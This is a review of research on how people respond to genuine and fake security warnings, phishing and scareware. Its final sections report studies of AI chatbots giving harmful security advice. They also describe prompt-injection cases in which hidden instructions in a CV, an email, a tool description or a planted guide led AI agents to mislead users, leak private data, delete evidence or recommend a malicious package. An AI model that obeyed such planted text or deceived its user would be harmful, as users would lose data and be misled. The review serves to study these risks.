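Onarlioglu, Yilmaz and colleagues, in *Insights into User Behavior in Dealing with Internet Attacks*, compared experts with other people. They recruited 164 volunteers online. By their own account, 43 per cent were non-technical, 20 per cent worked or studied in a technical field, and 38 per cent were security specialists. The volunteers judged 44 harmless and malicious web links, emails and downloads.

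The specialists chose the right action on web links 74 per cent of the time on average, and the non-technical group 57 per cent. On emails, the specialists averaged 85 per cent and the non-technical group 78 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Onarlioglu and colleagues suggest that ordinary users learn to avoid common email scams by seeing so many of them. One participant said of an email, "Looks good. But I don't trust it, I don't know why".

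In 56 per cent of the wrong answers, people had judged a harmless item to be malicious. The researchers attributed this to the setting, since people who sign up for a security test expect attacks. They might be much less suspicious at home, so the experiment is a better guide to how groups compare than to how often people make each error in daily life.

Yılmaz's thesis on the same research, *Insights into User Behavior in Dealing with Common Internet Attacks* (2011), includes a scareware test that the published paper omits. The 164 volunteers saw an alert from an antivirus program and a web pop-up that imitated a virus scan. In response, 122 volunteers said they would follow the antivirus program's recommendation, and 81 believed the fake scan. If both answers count as obeying, H is 74 per cent, F is 49 per cent and d′ is about 0.67. This estimate is rough because it rests on one message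 of each kind.

The fake scan persuaded some people by listing an exaggerated number of infected files. One self-described security expert said he would reinstall the system. Only 23 people showed that they knew what scareware was, and just one of them was non-technical. Some people avoided the trap because they knew that a website cannot scan a computer without permission. This knowledge is more useful than the ability to spot bad design, because it works even when the fake window looks real.

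### Suspicion and willingness to install

A person who suspects a message might still follow it to be on the safe side. In *Perceived deception*, Ormond, Warkentin and colleagues (2016) studied how suspicion relates to willingness to use scareware. They showed university staff a screenshot of a fake antivirus warning and analysed 213 responses. On scales from 1 to 5, respondents rated the message's deceptiveness at 4.54 on average and their intention to use the software at 1.46.

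People who found the message more deceptive were less willing to use the software, but the link was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived deception went with a decrease of about 0.17 standard deviations in intention to use the software. Perceived deception and people's confidence that they could detect it together explained only 7.2 per cent of the variation in intention. One likely reason is that nearly everybody was already suspicious, which left little variation to explain.

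These staff seem far warier than the students who clicked OK on most fakes, but they were answering questions about a picture and had no task to return to. Ormond and colleagues also showed no genuine warning, so their results don't show whether the staff judged well or were distrustful in general. Confident people were more likely to call the message deceptive, but they might have said the same of a real one. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, students' confidence in telling scams from genuine messages had almost no relation to how many imitations they accepted.

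Knowing about scams was more useful, though part of its effect was to make students more cautious. With unlimited time, students who said they knew more about scam techniques accepted fewer imitations (a correlation of −0.36) but also fewer genuine messages (−0.23). During the memory task, their knowledge made no clear difference.

### The cues people use

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, 61 per cent of students' reasons for accepting a message concerned its persuasive content, such as a trusted company, an urgent problem or a possible loss. Only 28 per cent concerned signs of authenticity, such as spelling or a link. When students declined a message, their most common reason (41 per cent) was that it had not persuaded them, for instance because it seemed unimportant or vague. Signs of authenticity accounted for 35 per cent of their reasons for declining. Many students who rejected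 a fake had therefore not recognised it as fake, and might have rejected a genuine warning that seemed equally unimportant or vague.

Forgers can copy most of the signs people mentioned. One student trusted a message because "it supplies a link below so it seems more trustworthy", but the imitations had links too. Company names, logos and copyright symbols take seconds to reproduce, and a careful forger can correct the spelling. In the experiments, researchers made the fakes detectable by planting errors in them. If a forger leaves no errors, genuine and fake messages look the same, and d′ falls to zero for anyone who judges by appearance, however skilled.

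Some cues mislead people. Non-technical people in Onarlioglu and colleagues' study distrusted a harmless Amazon link because it was long and full of numbers. Many of them later accepted a fake PayPal link because it was short and easy to read. Distrusting long links sometimes protected them, since some malicious links are also long, but a criminal can choose a short address.

The sender's address is a better cue. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), an eye-tracking study of phishing (fraudulent messages that imitate trustworthy ones), found that people looked at the address in 64 per cent of the cases where they resisted a fraudulent email, and in 36 per cent of the cases where they fell for one. More careful people may both look at addresses and resist fraud for other reasons, so the difference does not prove that looking protected them. Criminals have also sent messages from genuine accounts,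 as happened with the benefits provider.

People also consider whether a request is normal. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of fraudulent emails written by AI and tailored to each recipient, participants were often suspicious of requests to check a password or verify an account, even when the email looked professional. Some said a real request would have come by phone, through Teams or on an internal website. A forger who can copy a logo may not know how a particular office communicates. But this check only helps people who know what a normal request looks like, and someone whose computer shows a virus warning may never have seen a genuine one.

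Wogalter suggested that companies add distinctive features to their genuine warnings, but he doubted that anyone could design a warning criminals could not duplicate.

### What training changes

After the 2008 experiment, Wogalter's advice was "Don't click OK – close the box instead." This is sensible for browser pop-ups, but it asks people to treat them all alike. In signal detection terms, it raises the threshold for trusting a pop-up without improving people's ability to tell genuine ones from fakes. People who follow it need another way to get genuine updates.

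Morgan, Soteriou and colleagues (2019), in *Attempting to Reduce Susceptibility to Fraudulent Computer Pop-Ups*, trained people to recognise fake pop-ups and measured how they responded to both fake and genuine ones. Fifty students did a memory task with pop-ups, as in the earlier experiments. The researchers then told two groups which errors had marked the fakes, such as a missing company name or a misspelt word, and had them look for such errors in five short texts. One of these groups also saw an invented ranking of its performance, meant to encourage effort. A control group searched the texts for ordinary words, such as colours. All three groups then repeated the memory task with new pop-ups.

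| Group | Genuine accepted, before → after | Fakes accepted, before → after | d′, before → after | c, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 84% → 85% | 73% → 60% | 0.38 → 0.79 | −0.82 → −0.66 |
| Training with ranking | 87% → 93% | 81% → 70% | 0.25 → 0.92 | −1.01 → −0.99 |
| Control | 64% → 71% | 56% → 68% | 0.19 → 0.09 | −0.25 → −0.50 |

Both trained groups accepted fewer fakes and no fewer genuine messages, so their discrimination improved while their caution changed little. This is a better result than in the invented example, and counting only clicks on fakes would not have revealed it. The students also took no longer to decide after training, so they must have used the same few seconds better.

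The trained students still accepted 60 to 70 per cent of the fakes. The control group's results are hard to interpret, because even before the training it accepted far fewer genuine and fake messages than the other groups. It was tested after them, and three of its members declined nearly every fake. The researchers also ran the second test in the same session as the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

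Half of the fakes in the second test contained kinds of error that the training had not covered. The trained students did not do significantly worse on these, but with only 34 of them, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Every fake contained errors, and no genuine message did. The training would be of little help against a fake with no visible errors.

In a more recent experiment, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to help write emails for an imaginary company (*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*). Thirty people took a short course on nine signs of phishing and then sorted the emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Across the 146 emails analysed, participants correctly identified 88.8 per cent of the legitimate ones and 74.7 per cent of the fraudulent ones. If answering "legitimate" is treated as obeying, d′ is about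 1.9, far higher than in the pop-up experiments.

Winokur and colleagues had no untrained group and did not test people before the course, so it is unclear how much of this is due to the training. The participants also knew they were looking for fraud and had no other task to return to. Their confidence was only a modest guide to whether they were right, averaging 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 70 for wrong ones.

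Warning signs also led people to reject legitimate emails. Winokur and colleagues counted six such signs, including links, urgent language and requests for personal information. With each additional sign, the odds that people would correctly accept a legitimate email fell by about 32 per cent. Urgent language appeared in 62 per cent of the fraudulent emails but only 10 per cent of the legitimate ones, so distrusting urgency worked well for these emails. It works badly for urgent security instructions because the genuine ones are urgent too, and a person who has learned that urgency means fraud may ignore a real warning about a serious fault.

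Many other studies cannot show whether training improves judgement. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) reviewed 82 papers but could calculate effect sizes for only 37, because the rest reported too little information. Results from schemes that reward people for reporting suspicious emails are also hard to interpret, because a person can earn points by reporting everything. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2022 study in which a leaderboard for reporting phishing outperformed ordinary training and warnings, but needed careful adjustment to manage false alarms.

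### Newer browsers and email programs

The pop-up experiments used messages in the style of older Windows software, and no one seems to have directly repeated the 2008 experiment on a current browser. Williams and colleagues included Adobe Flash Player among the brands in their messages, but Adobe stopped supporting it at the end of 2020, so any offer of a Flash update today is fake.

Browsers now cover the whole page with a warning when they detect a dangerous site. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, in which the warnings protected users from malicious and fraudulent sites about 75 to 90 per cent of the time. Early designs generally failed to protect people, so the old experiments may underestimate how often people now obey a genuine warning.

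But those figures give only H, and only for warnings that are easy to obey. A person obeys a browser warning by leaving a page, which usually does little harm even if the warning is mistaken. A fake alert asks for a payment, a download or a phone call. We also can't infer from high obedience to browser warnings how people respond to a web page that imitates one. Tech support scammers already copy whole Windows error screens.

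An email program can also help people examine a link before they open it. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan play an employee working through an inbox. Some of them, after clicking a link, had to pick out, highlight or retype the part of the address that identifies the website before the link would open. If their answer did not match the real destination, they saw a warning.

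Fraudulent emails succeeded 74 per cent of the time with an ordinary inbox and 35 per cent with these tasks. Displaying the address again and asking for confirmation reduced the rate only to 57 per cent. The tasks helped most when the address differed from the real one by a character or so, cutting the rate from 79 to 17 per cent. The tasks took seven to ten seconds on average.

The tasks also led people to reject more genuine emails, but greater caution probably does not explain the whole improvement. If people with an ordinary inbox opened 90 per cent of genuine links, and the tasks only made them more cautious, then as the share of fraudulent links opened fell from 74 to 35 per cent, the share of genuine links opened would have fallen from 90 to about 60 per cent. Lain and colleagues describe the increase in wrongly rejected emails as moderate.

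This method works because it directs attention to the website's address, which a criminal cannot freely choose because the real one belongs to somebody else. People still need to know the correct address. The tasks would not have helped people spot the harmful guides on the real ChatGPT and Claude sites, because the address was correct and the danger was in the command.

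## Why do people obey some warnings and ignore others?

In the pop-up experiment by Williams and colleagues, students relied more on persuasive content when a message gave less proof of its origin. Persuasive content made up 57 per cent of the reasons for accepting genuine messages, 61 per cent for imitations and 70 per cent for messages that named no source. One student wrote, "when I hear threats I instantly think that I need to fix it".

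People ignore many warnings, including true ones. Whether they obey depends partly on the warning's wording, the website involved, how often they have seen the warning before and how much trouble it takes to obey.

### Concrete and vague threats

In *Reading this may harm your computer* (2014), David Modic and Ross Anderson tried to improve honest warnings by using scammers' techniques. They tested appeals to authority, appeals to what other people do, concrete threats and vague threats. According to SKK Technologies (2019), they recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and recorded how much each type of warning influenced them.

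The concrete version of the warning worked best. In it, people read that the site ahead definitely contained dangerous software that would try to steal their bank and credit card details. In the vague version, they read that the page possibly contained software that "may harm your computer". Anderson writes on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that authority had some effect, since people who trusted the maker of their browser would avoid a page that its security team had confirmed as malicious. Appeals to what other people do had no effect, which surprised the researchers.

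The concrete threat is more detailed, but it is also more certain ("confirmed" rather than "possible") and describes a worse outcome, so any of these differences could have persuaded people. However, *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, cites a separate study of phishing warnings by Egelman and Schechter, who also found that explaining the specific threat may lead fewer people to ignore a warning.

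### Authority and urgency

Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, studied nine simulated phishing emails that an organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees over six weeks. They rated each email for signs of authority and urgency, then looked at how many employees had clicked the link. Authority had a stronger effect on clicking than urgency did.

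The study included many employees but only nine emails, and the emails were not matched pairs that differed only in authority. If the authoritative emails also concerned more important subjects, the subjects could explain some of the clicks.

A small laboratory study suggests the opposite. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, Omer and Pöhn (2026) presented 12 people in Munich with five invented messages, each in five formats: an ordinary email, an email addressed to them by name, a text message, a phone recording and a pop-up. Participants said whether they would respond to each version, giving 60 answers per message. The counts here are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

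| Appeal | Message | Would respond, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Greed | Amazon offers early access to a Black Friday deal | 24 |
| Trust | Netflix has updated the account details | 20 |
| Fear | PayPal has frozen the account after unusual activity | 16 |
| Curiosity | Google gives access to a folder about an office party | 14 |
| Authority | A company's finance chief urgently asks the recipient to open a report | 8 |

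The study had only 12 participants and one message for each appeal, so this ranking could easily change in a larger study. The authority message also suited the participants poorly, because a finance chief has no authority over people who have never worked for him. Participants pretended to have a different name but otherwise remained themselves, and half of them were under 23. The message's urgency also made at least one person suspicious, who asked, "Why do I have to download the file immediately?"

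The PayPal message is the closest to an urgent security instruction. Five of the 12 people would have responded to it if it had arrived as an email, two if it had been a pop-up and one if it had been a phone call. Some said they distrusted pop-ups or phone calls in general. One person said the message would make them uneasy, but they would check the PayPal app. This is a good way to find out whether an account is frozen without using anything the sender supplied.

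Some people are also more likely to click than others, whatever the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between employees. Clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of another click by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This effect was larger when the next email used similar persuasion, so many employees had apparently not learned to resist an appeal that had just fooled them.

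### Familiar websites

Google Chrome covers a page with a warning if the site is on Google's list of dangerous websites. Almuhimedi and colleagues analysed 3,875,758 of these warnings, shown over 28 days in early 2014 to people who had agreed to share statistics. Users ignored 25.4 per cent of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1 per cent of warnings about sites that were new to them.

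These warnings were very rarely wrong. To find out why people ignored them, the researchers showed screenshots to 1,397 Mechanical Turk workers. Some saw a warning about YouTube and others saw one about an unknown blog. The link to the site came from either a friend's Facebook post or a poor-quality song lyrics site. Participants believed a well-known website was unlikely to contain malware, so they thought the warning was probably a mistake. They were more willing to heed a warning about an unfamiliar site.

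A hundred safe visits to a website are some evidence that its owners are honest, but little evidence that criminals didn't break into it this morning. The TerminalFix campaign took advantage of this by showing false security checks on real websites that visitors had no reason to distrust.

Familiarity with a site only partly explains why people ignored warnings in the Chrome data. The daily share of warnings ignored ranged from 15.6 to 54.3 per cent for familiar sites, but only from 9.3 to 17.2 per cent for new ones. People did not ignore more warnings overall on days when more of the blocked sites were familiar.

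People may be more likely to obey a warning when other sources confirm it. On February 9, 2013, criminals compromised an advertising network, and Chrome displayed warnings on popular sites including YouTube and ABC News. The share of warnings that people ignored fell from 15 to 8 per cent, even though the sites were very well known. Several news outlets had told readers to obey the warnings, and people who searched for an explanation found others reporting the same thing. This confirmation may have persuaded people who would otherwise have trusted YouTube over their browser, though a single day is not enough to establish this.

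Google could have made the warnings impossible to ignore by removing the button that lets people continue. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that a determined person might then switch off the protection altogether or open the site in a browser that does not block it.

### Repeated warnings

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains for changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition.

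The researchers also tested polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. Brain activity fell less with these, and people's mouse movements in a separate experiment also showed less habituation.

People may still obey a warning when their brains respond to it less. The brain generally responds less to a picture it has just processed, and a driver who barely looks at a stop sign may still stop. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore tested behaviour as well in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined, but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week experiment in which people installing apps on their phones saw warnings about what each app could access. People obeyed these warnings less over time, but the decline was slower among those who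 saw warnings whose design changed.

People may also ignore a warning because it has been wrong before. This differs from habituation because a person can notice the warning, read it and reasonably conclude that it is another false alarm. A new design may win back attention, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate. A reader's comment on Light Blue Touchpaper quotes a passage from Modic and Anderson's paper in which false alarms are the leading reason people gave for turning off browser warnings.

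That paper is less helpful on whether experts are more likely to turn warnings off. Another reader found that one passage links computer skill to turning them off and another links it to keeping them on.

### When ignoring advice makes economic sense

Cormac Herley, whose argument about unfalsifiable security claims came up earlier, thinks people often have good reason to refuse. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009), he compares the effort that security advice demands with the harm it prevents. Suppose the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H. Following it is worthwhile only if:

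yearly cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Herley applied this to the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 per cent of users a year, and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours recovering. The average user therefore lost 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes a year. Someone who spent one minute a day inspecting addresses would use 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

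By his formula, advice that prevented half of these cases would justify at most 1.11 minutes of effort a year, or about 0.18 seconds a day. He gave the figure as 0.36 seconds a day, which is the limit for advice that prevents all of them, so the correction strengthens his case.

The comparison in money is just as lopsided. Herley estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. That was less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of the time. Valuing everyone's time at twice the minimum wage, he calculated that one minute a day for all 180 million people came to $15.9 billion a year, while victims' clean-up time came to $96 million. Banks also repaid most stolen money, so customers often had even less to gain.

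Herley also cited certificate warnings, which browsers display when they cannot confirm a website's identity. As far as he could determine, every such warning users saw was a false alarm, usually caused by a legitimate site with an expired or badly configured certificate. Most phishing sites at the time had no certificate, so they did not trigger the warning.

Herley accepted that much security advice is beneficial, but he wanted experts to drop outdated advice, rank the rest by importance and direct it at the people most at risk.

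### How far Herley's argument reaches

The result depends heavily on how often the advice applies. In his phishing example, a precaution that halves the risk saves 1.11 minutes a year, so it is just worth following if it takes one minute a year. People would have to inspect web addresses every day, but they might need to install an urgent patch only occasionally. A rare instruction can therefore be worth the time even if daily advice isn't.

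The size of the loss matters too. People who reported fake support scams to the FBI in 2025 lost about $44,700 on average. If a person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that much in a year, the expected loss is $4.47, or about 18 minutes of effort at Herley's rate of $14.50 an hour. That is still far less than a minute a day, but it is more than enough time for one phone call to check a suspicious message. The bank may not repay the money, because the guarantees Herley cites cover transfers the customer did not authorise, and people who pay a fake technician usually make the payment themselves.

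Another problem is that Herley treats existing losses as the most that advice could save, even though many people were already taking some care when those losses occurred. If everyone stopped, criminals would probably succeed more often, so the current total understates what existing precautions achieve.

Ignoring a warning can also make sense for an employee even when it is bad for the employer. In Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier says people are unlikely to change their habits if breaking a security rule has no consequences for them. An employee who ignores a warning in order to finish a report on time gets the benefit, while the company bears most of the cost of a break-in.

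Herley inferred from people's behaviour that they weigh costs and benefits. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested this with real money. The researchers invited 150 Mechanical Turk workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5. They told each person that a "hacker", really a computer program, had a 1, 20 or 50 per cent chance of emptying the account. Participants could reduce this risk by half or by 90 per cent by agreeing to enter a code from a text message at every login. The researchers used each person's wage to estimate the value of the extra time this took.

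Slightly more than half of the participants made the choice that was best for them financially. This supports Herley less than it seems to, because choosing at random between two options would also be right half the time. But participants did respond to the figures, taking the protection more often when the risk was higher. Those facing medium risk chose correctly 58 per cent of the time in the first round and 69 per cent in the second. Participants' earlier decisions best predicted what they did next, so habit mattered as well as calculation.

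Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people their chance of an attack. Fagan (2017) found that people who do not follow expert advice commonly see the risk as lower than people who do. Those who ignore the advice may be weighing drawbacks and benefits sensibly, but with a mistaken estimate of the danger. Redmiles and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 43 per cent of participants ran an unknown program on their computers for one dollar. Probably not all of them had weighed the risk and judged it to be worth less than a dollar.

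### Updates that go wrong

People can judge how much trouble an update will cause by the last one they installed. In *Betrayed By Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed Windows users who were not computer experts. After a bad experience with one update, many decided not to install later ones, even if they were important for security. The bad experience could be as minor as an unwelcome change to how a program looked.

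Security updates are a credence good, meaning that people cannot fully judge their value even after installing them. A device's owner notices a moved button within minutes but never sees the attack that an update prevented. Someone who judges updates by experience will therefore remember nearly all of the drawbacks and hardly any of the benefits.

Many people also don't know what their computers are doing. Wash, Rader and colleagues (2014), in *Out of the Loop*, compared what 37 Windows 7 users believed about their computers with the computers' own records. Twenty-eight of the users misunderstood something about what was happening, and more than half could not manage their computers as they intended. Someone who decides to install only security updates may therefore fail to do so, or may refuse one by accident.

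Interviews like Vaniea's can show how a bad update leads people to refuse later ones, but they rely on memory and cannot measure how many security updates people miss for this reason. They do suggest that software companies should release security fixes separately from changes to a program's appearance, so that people who dislike a new design can install the fix without it.

During the memory task, Williams's students who scored higher on general trust in other people accepted slightly fewer genuine updates (a correlation of −0.26). The researchers suggest that people who expect good intentions from others may see less need for protection. With unlimited time, students who had more trust in messages from their own computer accepted more genuine messages (0.28), but also more imitations (0.44).

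### Does urgency make people careless?

Security advisers often say that scammers use urgency to stop people thinking. Much of the evidence comes from descriptions of fraudulent messages. These show that criminals often mention deadlines, but they may do so out of habit or because other criminals do. To learn whether a deadline changes anyone's decision, researchers need to compare people who face one with people who do not.

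Ratings of urgency also cannot show whether urgency itself makes people obey. Williams, Hinds and Joinson rated the urgency of emails that an organisation had already sent, while Omer and Pöhn asked participants how urgent each message felt. In both studies, the urgent messages differed from the others in many ways besides urgency. People may also call a message urgent because they have already decided it is important.

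In the pop-up experiment, students judged the same messages during the memory task and with unlimited time, and did worse during the task. Every message was urgent, so the wording cannot explain the difference. A stated deadline may have little effect on people with plenty of time, and busy people may respond hastily even without one.

Even under pressure, the students did some checking. They spent longer on messages that named no source (6.0 seconds) than on genuine messages (5.5) or imitations (5.4), and they accepted fewer of them. Students who were impulsive or had little self-control were no more likely than others to accept false messages. We would expect them to be if urgency worked mainly by making rash people act, though three messages of each kind may be too few to reveal a weak connection.

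Distraction can also make people ignore true warnings. In another Brigham Young experiment, *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues interrupted people in the middle of a task with security messages. Their brains responded less to the messages than when they had no other task, and the people whose responses dropped most were more likely to disregard the messages. When the researchers waited for a less busy moment, people disregarded fewer messages.

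Pressure can make people more or less likely to obey. When they were busy, Williams's students and the older group accepted more messages overall, while people in the Brigham Young experiment disregarded more of them. Perhaps busy people do whatever seems to get them back to work soonest, such as clicking OK in the 2008 pop-up experiment.

The evidence suggests that people judge security messages worse when their attention is on something else. It is less clear how much a stated deadline adds to this effect. In practice, a genuine warning should interrupt people only if the danger is immediate.

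### The same cues in honest warnings and scams

Criminals have long copied honest warnings, just as Modic and Anderson used scammers' techniques to write theirs. Shipman's announcement of the 2008 experiment for NC State includes the researchers' example of a typical fake. The criminal names a threat ("Warning, your computer is infected with spyware"), borrows Microsoft's authority by saying that Windows needs to install updates, and offers an easy remedy, which is to click OK.

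| Cue | Honest use | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete threat | A browser maker explains that a site steals card details | A fake technician names a specific virus |
| Authority | A browser's security team confirms the danger | A stranger poses as Apple Support |
| Urgency | A company asks users to patch a fault that attackers are already exploiting | A pop-up demands a "critical update" |
| Familiarity | A browser uses the same warning page each time | A false security check copies one that people complete every day |

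If a company makes its warnings more concrete, more people will probably obey them. Criminals can then copy the wording, and people who have learned to take detailed warnings seriously may believe the copy. Criminals can even give more detail than an honest company, which can only report what it has found.

Polymorphic warnings involve a similar trade-off. Their changing design keeps people's attention, but people used to seeing genuine warnings in many designs have less reason to suspect an unfamiliar one. The Brigham Young experiments measured attention and obedience to genuine warnings, but did not test whether the changing designs made people easier to fool with a fake.

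## Do people notice when an AI assistant gives bad security advice?

In experiments, many people who asked an AI assistant how to protect a computer failed to notice harmful advice, and some followed it even though they had doubts. Unlike the people who received unsolicited pop-ups and emails in the earlier experiments, they had chosen their adviser and wanted an answer.

### A chatbot that began to give harmful advice

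In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people who did not work in computer security set up a Windows computer with the help of a chatbot. The researchers told them to imagine they had a new job working from home, and that their employer had given them a laptop and a chatbot that specialised in security advice. They also told participants, falsely, that the study was about how useful the chatbot was.

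Each person had five tasks: choosing a password and setting up a firewall (a program that controls which network connections a computer accepts), antivirus software, disk encryption and an automatic screen lock. During the first three tasks, the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice. They rotated the order of the tasks so that both versions gave advice on every topic.

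Of the 15 people, eight followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it, which leaves three who followed none. Each person did two tasks with the harmful version, so these figures imply that people followed its advice in 20 of 30 tasks, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 16. By either count, people followed the harmful advice in more than half of the tasks.

The participants had no internet access, so they could check the chatbot's advice only against what they already knew or by asking it again. At home, a person could look up the recommended length of a password in a few seconds, and might follow harmful advice less often. The task descriptions also told participants to base their settings on the chatbot's advice, and participants knew researchers were observing them. But an employee whose company supplies a chatbot has similar reasons to follow its advice.

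After each task, people rated how trustworthy the instructions were. Lit and colleagues counted 34 of 42 ratings of the sound version as trust, but only 11 of 28 ratings of the harmful version. If trusting an instruction counts as obeying it, d′ is about 1.15, higher than in any of the pop-up experiments. This probably overstates how well people protected themselves, because they followed the harmful advice in at least 16 tasks but trusted it in only 11. The ratings also partly reflected behaviour, because when someone chose the middle of the scale, the researchers used that person's comments and actions to decide whether they had trusted the chatbot.

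One participant had little confidence that the instructions were correct but wrote, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions". The alternatives were to leave the task unfinished or guess at the settings, and someone who knows nothing about firewalls may prefer doubtful advice to none.

### Why some advice aroused suspicion

| Topic | Harmful advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
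|---|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the disk unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports, which let in outside connections | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |

With five or six people per topic, the exact order means little, but participants' comments help explain it. Even without knowing how locking or encryption works, they could imagine what might happen if they left a work computer unlocked or customers' data unencrypted, but few could do the same for a firewall port.

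People should run only one antivirus program at a time. The advice to run more than one persuaded people because it sounded logical that a second program may catch a virus the first one misses. One participant called this "a smart move". Those who distrusted the advice mostly relied on something they had already learned, such as the rule about running only one.

Lit and colleagues had expected people to spot the bad password advice easily. The chatbot claimed that long passwords were outdated, and the researchers suggest that people who had seen many different password rules took this for just another rule. One participant complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its advice, then made a password from a person's name and a pet's name.

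Some people also doubted good advice. The version of the assistant meant to give sound advice told one participant that the default firewall settings should be fine for most users. The participant found this unhelpful because it did not explain how to set up the firewall. Correct advice to leave a setting alone can seem like no help. Only half of the people who did the firewall task with this version reported finishing it. But this version also made unintended mistakes, such as recommending a screen-lock delay of 30 minutes or more, so some of the distrust was justified.

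People's trust also depended on whether the chatbot's directions worked. One participant rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock but still raised their trust rating, apparently because the chatbot correctly described where to find the setting. Another lost all trust after trying its firewall directions in the wrong program. Users can see immediately whether a menu is where the chatbot said it would be, but this doesn't show whether they should change the setting, because an attacker would also have reason to give accurate directions.

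### When a third party manipulates the agent

Lit and colleagues trained their chatbot to mislead people. An attacker can also make an AI agent that wasn't trained this way mislead its user, by planting false information or hidden instructions in something the agent reads. This is called agent-mediated deception. The attacker may have no contact with the user, unlike the criminals in the chatbot-site scams, who wrote the harmful guide and brought readers to it.

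In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people, each on three of nine tasks of this kind. In one task, hidden text in a CV led the agent to exaggerate a candidate's qualifications. In another, a malicious email got the agent to send private information to the attacker and delete the evidence. In a third, a false description of a taxi-booking tool made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare.

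The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about deception. After each task, they asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. One group saw a general notice about risks at the start. A second group saw a small reminder with every answer. A third group saw an alert when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

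| Protection | People | Tasks attempted | Manipulations noticed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
| Reminder with every answer | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |

The group sizes in this table come from the paper's results. The methods section says people were randomly assigned to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but groups of those sizes could not produce rates of exactly 20.0 and 25.0 per cent. The sizes in the results fit every rate if each person's three tasks are counted separately, and the third and fourth columns use that count. The rates are therefore shares of tasks, although the paper's summary presents 8.6 per cent as a share of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28 per cent) noticed at least one manipulation.

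The uneven group sizes also weaken the comparison. Equal random assignment would almost never put 183 people in one group and 60 in each of the others. If the researchers tested most of the first group earlier, for instance, the groups may have differed in ways other than the warnings they saw.

### What the alerts achieved

Even when an alert stopped their work at the right moment, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. Some of the improvement over the opening notice may be due to suggestion, since people who have just dismissed a warning have a reason to answer "unsure". Fewer people could describe what had gone wrong; the paper gives 2.7 per cent for the group with the opening notice and, apparently on the same measure, 17.2 per cent for the group with alerts.

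Alerts seemed to help most when the problem was easy to see. In a task about job applications, the manipulated agent spelled "University" as "Universität" in a cover letter. With the opening notice, 6 per cent of people noticed, compared with 40 per cent with alerts. In the taxi fare task, the rate rose only from 8 to 15 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since people can see an odd word on the page but must look up the real fare to know that a plausible one is wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but the samples were small. About 20 people saw the alerts in each task, so 40 per cent is eight people and 15 per cent is three.

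Some people who missed the manipulation took the warnings as a sign of quality. One said an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who missed the manipulation, those who saw reminders or alerts often reported a larger increase in trust than those who saw only the opening notice. These warnings may have done harm, because the people who saw them came away trusting an agent that had just misled them.

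About three-quarters of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed the problem no more often than the others did (8.0 per cent against 8.9). People who said the agent's output did not match their expectations noticed it far more often than the rest (24 per cent against 7). However, participants answered both questions after the task, so they may have called the output inconsistent because they had already noticed something wrong.

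### Did professionals notice less?

In the task closest to an urgent security instruction, a programmer asked an agent how to add a package, which is ready-made software that other programs can use. The researchers had planted a false guide among the documents the agent consulted, so it recommended a malicious package named "deepseek-ai" to resemble a legitimate one. None of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of the other participants.

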